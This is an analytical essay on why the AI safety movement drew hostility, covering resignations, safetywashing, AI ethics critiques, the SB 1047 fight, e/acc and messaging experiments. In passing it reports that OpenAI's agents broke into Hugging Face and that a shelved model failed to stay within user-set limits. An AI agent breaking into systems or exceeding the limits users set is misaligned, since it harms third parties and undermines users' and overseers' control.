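Those who resigned made sacrifices that a marketing campaign would not require. Coxon left before his equity vested, according to NDTV (September 2026). Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google that autumn because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, had been prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Their willingness to make such sacrifices makes it more likely that they were sincere, but their forecasts could still be wrong.

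Employees also published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Signing a letter is less risky than resigning, since signatories keep their salaries and a long list of names protects each of them. But signing can damage a career, and the letter is awkward for an employer that wants to appear in control.

The companies' sacrifices are harder to interpret. Axios (August 2026), in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face", reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", covered a larger step, OpenAI's decision to shelve a model it had planned to release in October. These decisions delayed products while rivals kept working, which a company would hardly need to do just to advertise.

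However, OpenAI took both steps after its agents had broken into another company, while it faced lawsuits and investigations. The shelved model had also failed to stay reliably within the limits users set, which might put off even customers who had never heard of existential risk. Fear of liability and ordinary quality control could explain much of what OpenAI did. Unlike the marketing theory, both explanations assume that the danger was real enough to cost the company money.

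### Do people blame independent groups for what companies say?

Safetywashing could hurt the movement only if listeners treat it and the companies as one source. Outsiders have some reason to do so. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022) describes an imaginary world in which Exxon and Greenpeace both belong to a "fossil fuel community", go to the same parties and exchange staff, and compares this to relations between AI companies and safety researchers. An environmentalist who went to Exxon's parties would find it harder to persuade people that he had nothing to do with Exxon's greenwashing.

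Mistral's response to its F grade is a small example of the confusion, because it answered criticism from an independent charity with a complaint about its competitors. The French company told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe" was itself a risk. Mistral was defending its practice of publishing its models for others to adapt, though it also had an obvious motive for changing the subject.

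No study seems to have tested whether distrust of AI companies lowers trust in independent safety groups, so this last step in the argument is unproven. To test it, researchers could show one group an account of OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power and another a neutral article about the company, then give both the same warning from an independent charity and ask how far they trust it. About 400 people per group could detect a small effect (d = 0.2) four times out of five. A third group could read that the charity itself had exposed the broken promise, which might raise trust in the charity.

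The limited indirect evidence mostly suggests that safetywashing has not discredited safety warnings. In September 2026, after years of weak frameworks and broken pledges from AI companies, most Americans still wanted AI development to slow down. In polling by David Shor, reproduced by thezvi, 64% of voters thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If the companies' exaggerations had taught people to ignore warnings, these figures should be lower. The polls don't measure trust in the groups that give the warnings. But hardly anyone could explain effective altruism in 2025, so most people could not have transferred their distrust of the companies to its organisations.

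Legislators know the field better, and some turned to independent experts after the summer's break-ins. That autumn, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Its witnesses included Kokotajlo, METR president Chris Painter, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which also tests models for dangerous behaviour. By one sympathetic viewer's account, senators of both parties wanted new laws and stricter liability for developers. Senators who attend such a hearing are probably more worried about rogue AI than their colleagues, so their views may not be typical. But the hearing suggests that a company's failure can make its independent critics more useful to legislators, who need someone to check what the company says.

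Safetywashing is a particularly poor explanation for the hostility of Trump's officials. If insincerity had offended them, they would have attacked the companies when they broke their promises. But Sacks attacked Anthropic after it supported a safety law, and Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel its contract over the restrictions it refused to lift in February 2026, the same month it dropped its pledge to pause.

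## Why did AI ethics scholars and open-source developers turn against the movement?

AI ethics scholars and open-source developers criticised the AI safety movement long before Trump's officials took an interest in it, and for unrelated reasons. The scholars argued that talk of extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from people AI already harms. The developers feared that safety laws would stop them publishing their models.

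### The distraction argument

The scholars' case goes back to a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and a fourth co-author. It warned that ever larger language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a great deal of energy, repeat the prejudices of the text they learn from, and write so fluently that readers imagine a mind behind the words. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team together, and both lost their jobs in the dispute that followed, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. They had already suffered for warning about AI when the Future of Life Institute cited the paper in its March 2023 call for a pause.

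The four replied in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought fear of imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals. They complained that the letter addressed none of three harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data, synthetic media spreading widely, and a few people gaining too much power.

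Part of this complaint is that attention is limited, so stories about extinction leave less room for stories about underpaid workers. Another part is that describing AI as an agent with its own aims shifts responsibility from the people who build and sell a system to the system itself. A regulator who accepts that description may ask how to control the machine when they should be asking who must pay for the damage.

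The critics also asked whose priorities the letter served. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter set out priorities and a narrative benefiting the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, signed the letter in the same month that he registered a new AI company, xAI. This gave the critics a good reason to doubt his motives, but it does not show that the institute wrote the letter to help him, and many signatories had nothing to gain.

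Similar objections soon came from outside the field. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called for discussion of "actual risks". That wording assumes extinction is not an actual risk, but the safety movement thinks it is. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader accusation in a paper published in 2024. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they sought to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in the AI industry. They attributed this to a group of overlapping ideologies, abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, adherents of the first four look forward to technology transforming human beings and spreading intelligence through space.

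*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, and that the other ideologies in the bundle grew out of it or share its members. Gebru and Torres see the old discriminatory attitudes in the present communities, citing offensive statements by leading figures and a preoccupation with IQ. They also see a religious pattern in the belief that AGI will bring either paradise or doom. They argue that both promising paradise and warning of doom make AGI seem like the most important project in the world, which helps attract money to it.

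Gebru and Torres also make a practical objection, which is easier to test. Engineers can check whether a bridge or a medical device is safe because they know what it is for. A system meant to do everything has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. Gebru and Torres therefore regard "safe AGI" as a contradiction, and argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they already do. Many people in the safety movement would agree that nobody knows how to test such a system, and would say this is why they are worried.

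The historical argument is weaker. An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, and a person can fear losing control of AI without holding any opinion about transhumanism. The pejorative label "TESCREAL" also covers people who oppose one another. Jaiswal's list of rich men who share these ideologies or their vision of the future includes Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's main donors, but also Marc Andreessen, one of its fiercest opponents. Andreessen seems to have embraced the label. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) notes that his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while.

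Still, the paper is right that people who feared AGI helped to found and fund OpenAI and Anthropic. A scholar who thinks the whole AI race is harmful has reason to hold the movement partly responsible, even though some of its members now want to ban superintelligence.

### Do warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms?

For two years, both sides disputed the distraction argument with little evidence. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

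Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks and a third about benefits, while the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

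The headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18. If warnings about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

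In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the extinction group's rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. A small distracting effect on this measure is possible, but the evidence for it is poor.

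These ratings cannot fully test an argument about scarcity, because participants could give every risk the highest rating, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The participants also read five headlines only once, and none was deciding which charity to fund or which bill to debate. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. Her experiments are good evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction make ordinary readers indifferent to bias or lost jobs, but DAIR's complaint was more about editors, donors and lawmakers.

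### Did the warnings take money or law away from present harms?

The little evidence available does not show that AI ethics groups lost funding. The Ford Foundation's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year in 2021 ($1 million over three years) to $550,000 a year in August 2023 ($1.1 million over two years), after that spring's warnings about extinction. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, jobs and democracy.

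AI safety still gets far more money, mostly from Coefficient Giving. But one field takes money from another only if both draw on the same budget, and Moskovitz would probably not have given that money to DAIR if he had never heard of existential risk. The two fields more plausibly compete for university posts, government research grants and journalists' time, but nobody seems to have measured that competition.

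*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal documents on AI from 2020 to January 2026. It recorded which risks each document mentioned and whether the document also described specific measures.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26% |
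| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 39% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 5% |

The movement's central fear, that AI will pursue goals of its own, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination does. Privacy and fraud appear far more often than either. These figures make it hard to argue that concern about extinction has taken over federal policy. But the treatment of workers and concentration of power, the latter one of DAIR's three main concerns, are both near the bottom of the table. Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid such subjects because they involve disputes over who should gain and who should lose.

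The table is a limited test of the distraction argument. It counts proposals as well as laws, so a bill that nobody debated has the same weight as a law in force. It also gives totals for six years, so it can't show the change over time that the argument predicts. A better test would compare documents from before and after the spring of 2023 and allow for the growth in AI legislation of every kind.

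The evidence from individual events is mixed. The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one with effects on society. The organisers argued that other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation. But President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as tests of the most powerful models.

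Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. His AI plan that July told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. These actions did more damage to the ethics scholars' agenda in Washington than anything the safety movement is known to have done, and the people responsible were not allied with the safety movement.

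### How deep is the divide?

Most AI ethics and AI safety papers don't engage with the other field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and the researchers checked a sample. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright (1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers).

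So the ethics scholars were about four times as likely to attack the movement, but hardly any did so in their research. The hostility is more visible in open letters, newspaper articles and social media, where a few well-known people speak for a field that mostly works on other things.

The two fields seldom work together either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Random pairing between two fields of equal size would give about 50%. People usually write papers with colleagues who use the same methods, so this separation doesn't require dislike. But it means few researchers on either side know anyone who could correct a caricature of the other.

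Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think AI safety and AI ethics should start with problems they already share, such as opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. They found 59 papers that do something like this. One approach is to take a technical method for training models and use it to study whose moral values a system should follow. They do not claim that working on shared problems will reconcile the two fields' philosophies or funders. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new professional body, also tries to bring the fields together.

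AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, partly agrees with the movement. Its position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accepts that AI brings long-term risks and that future people matter. But it rejects the assumption that AGI is inevitable and objects to giving precise-looking probabilities for events that have never happened. It also argues that longtermist arithmetic will always override present concerns.

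Their last objection is correct for the version of the argument that counts future people. If only people alive today count, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves about 8,000 lives on average, which a government could weigh against other benefits. If 10¹⁵ people could live in the future and they count too, the same reduction saves a billion lives, and no programme against discrimination could outweigh it. Many of the warnings in 2026 were about people alive now, so they did not depend on counting future people.

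Müller and Spielkamp also argue that longtermist ethics suits AI companies because it focuses on risks that do not threaten their profits. This argument was more convincing when safety advocates mainly asked for research. It does not explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks.

The scholars' hostility seems to come more from how they see the movement's motives and from opposing values than from interests that actually conflict. They distrust the movement's donors, its ties to AI companies and its habit of ranking harms by size. The scholars and the safety movement both want companies to disclose more and to answer for what they build. They compete for places at summits and for news coverage, but so far there is little sign that the safety movement has gained at the scholars' expense.

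### Why open-source developers felt threatened

Open-source developers had more to lose, because many of them depend on models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. A university laboratory can examine the inner workings of such a model without a company's permission, a hospital can run one without sending patients' records elsewhere, and a start-up can build on one without paying a competitor.

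Safety advocates consider the same freedom dangerous because a developer cannot recall the weights once others have copied them, and someone with modest skill can remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, compared publishing the largest models to selling nuclear weapons in a shop.

A licensing law would make developers show that a model was safe before releasing it. A company that runs its model on its own computers can promise to watch for misuse, ban customers and switch the model off, but a developer who publishes the weights can't promise any of these things. The same rule could therefore let the company stay in business while making the open-source developer's work illegal. Open-source developers could see this without suspecting anyone's motives, but Sam Altman's request for licensing in 2023 made many of them suspicious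 as well.

How much danger open weights add depends on what people could do without them. If a criminal can find the same instructions in a library, the model adds little danger. In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks so that it could act later.

### The fight over SB 1047

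By then the dispute had moved to California. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. The final version applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and have an outside auditor check it every year
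- be able to shut down any copies they controlled
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack
- not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harm

The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. For a first violation that caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $10 million for a model whose training cost $100 million.

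Besides OpenAI, Google and Meta, the bill's opponents included Marc Andreessen's investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had invested in, warned that the bill would harm universities and open-source work. Mozilla and EleutherAI, nonprofits that support open software and open models, also raised concerns but had no comparable financial stake.

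Some of the opponents' claims were false. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator said developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Early versions of the bill mentioned perjury, but only for people who knowingly lied to the state about their models, and Wiener removed that provision in August. Critics also said developers would need a "kill switch" for every copy of an open model, but Wiener had already amended the bill in June to limit shutdowns to copies the developer controlled.

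The bill would not have applied directly to ordinary start-ups or to any leading open model of the time. The largest, Meta's Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two figures by six to estimate the calculations used in training:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

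That is 38% of the bill's threshold, but Meta's next large model might have crossed it. The developers' main complaint would then have been sound, because Meta would have remained responsible for altered versions unless somebody else had spent more than $10 million on the changes. A cautious lawyer might have told the company to stop publishing its best models, and thousands of people who would never have had to file a safety plan would then have lost access to them.

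The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not rely mainly on the open-source argument. He had recently signed more than a dozen other AI bills on subjects such as deepfakes and the use of performers' voices. California therefore passed laws on present harms while it was debating catastrophic risks, which is further evidence against the distraction argument.

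Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, what to do instead. They recommended more transparency, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. It has no shutdown rule and does not make developers liable for what other people do with published weights.

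### Did the movement create e/acc?

A few pseudonymous Twitter users started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022, before this fight began. The name is a parody of effective altruism. The best known of them called himself Beff Jezos, and *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. He and his allies argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy. They counted intelligence and markets among these systems, and concluded that people should speed up technological growth and not try to direct it from above.

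Rich supporters made effective accelerationism (e/acc) better known in 2023. Andreessen added "e/acc" to his profile, and that October his manifesto listed two of e/acc's pseudonymous founders among its "patron saints". OpenAI's board fired Altman the following month, which gave accelerationists a dramatic story about how effective altruists use power.

Richard Ngo called the safety movement's attacks on open source an own goal because he believed they had helped turn these accounts into a political force. A reader replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any regulation. Ngo answered that disagreeing is different from organising, and pointed out that Silicon Valley had quarrelled with Democrats for a decade before it organised against them. He thought enthusiasm for technology could have gone into some other cause if AI safety had not been such a convenient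 enemy.

Other readers doubted that restraint would have helped. One thought e/acc had probably been looking for a quarrel from the start, and that anything short of declaring open source safe forever would have provoked it. The movement's name supports this view, since the founders had chosen their enemy before most people had heard of any proposal to restrict open weights. This objection doesn't refute Ngo's reply about organisation, but he supported that reply only with his own impressions.

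His argument also doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, since they sell access to closed models and had little reason to fear for open weights. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had other grievances when they endorsed Trump in July 2024, including taxes and the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency. The open-source dispute probably brought e/acc some allies it would not otherwise have had, such as academics and the libertarians Ngo knew, but there is no good evidence that it caused the investors' opposition.

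Ngo suggested that advocates stop trying to cover every possible danger. If they mainly fear large companies and governments, he argued, they should leave open source alone and accept the small remaining risk. SB 53 was close to what he proposed, and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law a positive step. But SB 53 was also weaker than SB 1047 in other respects, so Meta may have welcomed it for reasons unrelated to open weights. Open-source developers' quarrel with the movement was mostly over a real conflict of interest, and it eased as the threat to their work decreased.

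## Has the movement communicated badly?

Some of the movement's quarrels may have been avoidable, but better wording would not have settled the one over open weights, because the developers stood to lose something. Richard Ngo's main critic thought people in AI safety were bad at diplomacy and communication, and many members say the same about themselves. The complaint covers several failings: talking mostly to each other, using jargon, frightening people, failing to separate the movement from the AI companies, ignoring what ordinary people worry about, and offending potential allies. Researchers have tested only some of these, and fixing one can make another worse.

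### What insiders say went wrong

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and asked, among other things, whether their community had made any big mistakes.

| Complaint | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract, theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor messaging | 6 |
| Helping to create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad | 5 |
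| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to those companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause is a mistake | 3 |
| Neglected the public and policy for too long | 3 |

These numbers are minimums, because the interviews did not cover every complaint with everyone. McLean also warned that his interviewees were not a representative sample.

They disagreed about what better messaging would be. Four thought that some people in the movement push views that are too extreme or strange, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go wrong. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, thought nearly the opposite. In his view, the community is too scared of sentences like "AI might take over", which get attention and state the concern clearly.

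The complaints about AI companies are only partly about communication. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, compared the situation to finding that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Outsiders who confuse the movement with the companies are partly responding to real ties between them, which better communication cannot remove. The ties also make the difference harder to explain, because some safety researchers who are well placed to explain it have signed contracts that limit what they may say about a present or former employer, in some cases for life.

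Two of the eight who complained of insularity were thinking of AI ethics scholars. These two thought many safety advocates had dismissed bias and concentrated power too quickly because they considered extinction far more important. Adam Gleave, who founded the research charity FAR.AI, said that both fields want independent audits and tests before release. If he is right, the movement offended people who wanted largely the same practical measures.

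### A field that talks to itself

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 essay in the online AI publication Transformer, explains how the field came to work apart from universities. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest donor, is Transformer's main funder and so helped pay for the criticism.

Peer review takes about three months even at the fastest conferences, which seems too long to someone who expects superintelligent AI within a few years. Many alignment researchers therefore post their findings on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers must first win the trust of existing members. Krueger once collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too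 busy. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, said academics had long felt the kind of suspicion people feel toward somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

Several readers of Transformer thought the essay was out of date. One pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in research grants and attracted twice as many worthwhile projects as it could fund. The same reader said most scholars on MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, publish at a main conference. Another mentioned that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, advertises on LinkedIn to find people from outside the community. Some of these readers work in the field and had reason to defend it, but the essay partly supports them. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

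Insularity probably damaged the movement's reputation among academics, who expect outsiders to be able to check a claim. It is a less convincing explanation for the hostility of 2026, because the field was more open by then than in 2015 but had far more enemies.

### Does the name matter?

Jargon should be easier to fix than insularity. Two of McLean's interviewees thought terms such as "x-risk" and "p(doom)" (someone's estimated probability of catastrophe) make the community sound like a cult.

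Rethink Priorities tested several of the movement's more formal terms on about 2,100 American adults. Some saw only a term, such as "effective altruism" or "existential security", some only a description of the idea, and the rest both. People liked most of the terms less without a description, but mainly because more of them gave a neutral answer, so the unfamiliar words seem to have confused people rather than annoyed them. "Longtermism" was the exception. People liked it least in all three conditions, so explaining it did not help.

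In a separate test with about 1,200 British adults, "AI safety" scored slightly higher than "effective altruism", and both scored much higher than "longtermism". Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would choose "effective giving", the second least popular item, over longtermism. Open Philanthropy gave Rethink Priorities $88,240 for experiments on how the public responds to such branding, and the grant probably paid for these tests.

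Before publishing, the researchers opened six markets on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions, on what the results would be. The favoured answers had probabilities of 60% to 72%, so about four of the six should have been right, but only two were. The bettors wrongly expected "effective altruism" to beat "global catastrophic risk reduction", and "effective giving" to beat "AI safety". Six questions are too few to prove that people who follow these debates misjudge the public, but the result is a reason to distrust confident advice about wording, including advice from insiders.

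For the general public, the label "effective altruism" is a small handicap at most. It matters more to people who already know it. The April 2026 Transformer essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* repeats a former Biden official's remark to Politico that Silicon Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Five months later the Defense Department used the name in a slogan. An official can attack "effective altruism" in front of millions of people who have never heard of it, but attacking "AI safety" the same way would be much harder because most people think safety is a good thing.

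### Do warnings about extinction repel people?

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran an experiment on tone with 1,200 Americans. One group read nothing, and the others each read one of three articles about AI that might escape control or help someone cause a catastrophe. One article described only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

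The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the group that read nothing (about 27 people and six, if the groups were equal in size). Readers found this article less credible than the others, which weakened its effect. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

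The fearful tone made the message somewhat less credible to readers, but it did not turn them against regulation. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain part of the result. She also described the work as "highly imperfect" and had not published it in a journal. Lightspeed Grants, which supported projects on existential risk, helped fund the study.

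*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reported a less favourable result for extinction as a theme. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans concerned with AI safety, and two partner organisations. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

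This method only compares messages with one another. A message gains a point when someone picks it as the best of four and loses a point when someone picks it as the worst, so the scores must average zero even if people find all 18 messages persuasive. Existential risk could finish last and still have moved people toward the movement's views. The test shows which messages a campaign with a limited budget should choose first, but not whether any of them drives people away.

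Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings fail because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The first explanation comes from terror management theory and is the weakest of the three, because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic effects in 2022. The third fits the results better, because people can easily picture job loss and harm to children but have never encountered a superintelligent machine.

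Other research suggests that people who resist the warning often have other priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% (about 9% of all adults) said that something else matters more, often climate change, which was the most common reason given.

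Existential risk also seems to work better at the end of a story than at the beginning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. A story that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moved to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that July, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and these don't show whether the same people would have rejected a message about catastrophe alone.

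None of these tests varied who was speaking. A warning might have very different effects depending on whether it came from a scientist, a billionaire's charity or a neighbour. Because the movement's critics mostly complain about who is behind it, the speaker may matter more than the wording.

### Jobs, children and data centres

If jobs and children move people more than extinction, the movement's long focus on elites looks like a mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. By April 2026 advocates were turning to social video instead. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, spoke of "this massive awareness gap with the public". The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, now trains people to explain AI safety on YouTube,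 TikTok and Instagram.

Transformer's April essay argues for going further and joining forces with people who have other complaints about AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First told its writer that protests about extinction will stay small, but that hundreds of people will turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He attributes all these problems to unaccountable billionaires gathering power. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March slightly supports his prediction. It was explicitly about the AI race, and it drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in a city where protests are common.

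Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes this strategy. He thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the vague support most people already have for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could lose both. He also expects a coalition that campaigns on everything to drop existential risk first, because the demands that draw large crowds to protests, such as a ban on new data centres, do little to stop an AI from escaping control. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate whether or not the movement takes part, and that the law will reflect the wishes of whoever has organised voters behind them.

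Both could be right, since a coalition might pass a law that does nothing about the danger the movement fears. A message that beats others in a comparison test may also fail to bring anyone to a meeting. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people who worry about their jobs seldom connect the worry with politics, and often think it is their own responsibility to retrain.

The broader message also risks losing people's trust, because an advocate who fears extinction but talks only about jobs can be suspected of a hidden agenda, as the movement's critics already allege. Humans First faced that suspicion when a newspaper traced its origins. Concrete warnings can be exaggerated as badly as apocalyptic ones. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 69% thought a superintelligent AI would be harmful. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026),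 published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank that is usually sceptical of regulation, reports that the survey also tested a political advert claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF objected that mainstream economists forecast nothing close to that. Blue Rose is not an AI safety group, but if the movement borrowed such a claim, its opponents could easily attack it for exaggerating.

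### What the 2025 book did

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went against most of this advice. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put extinction in the title, and Trippenbach and colleagues predicted that most of the public would dismiss such a stark message.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a test of the book's argument on an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, followed by questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went on largely unimpeded, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

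| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and none of the 15 who knew only a little became less worried. This is evidence against the idea that blunt warnings repel people who have not heard them before, but these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Half of the audience already put the risk at about 50% or higher, while the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey had said 5%. There was no comparison group, and some people may have raised their estimates because the speaker, Soares, clearly hoped they would. Soares also co-wrote both the book and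 the study. Two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support a conclusion about experts.

Kestin and Soares mention two other surveys that suggest a gap between the public and likely future elites. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. The surveys differ in date and method, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

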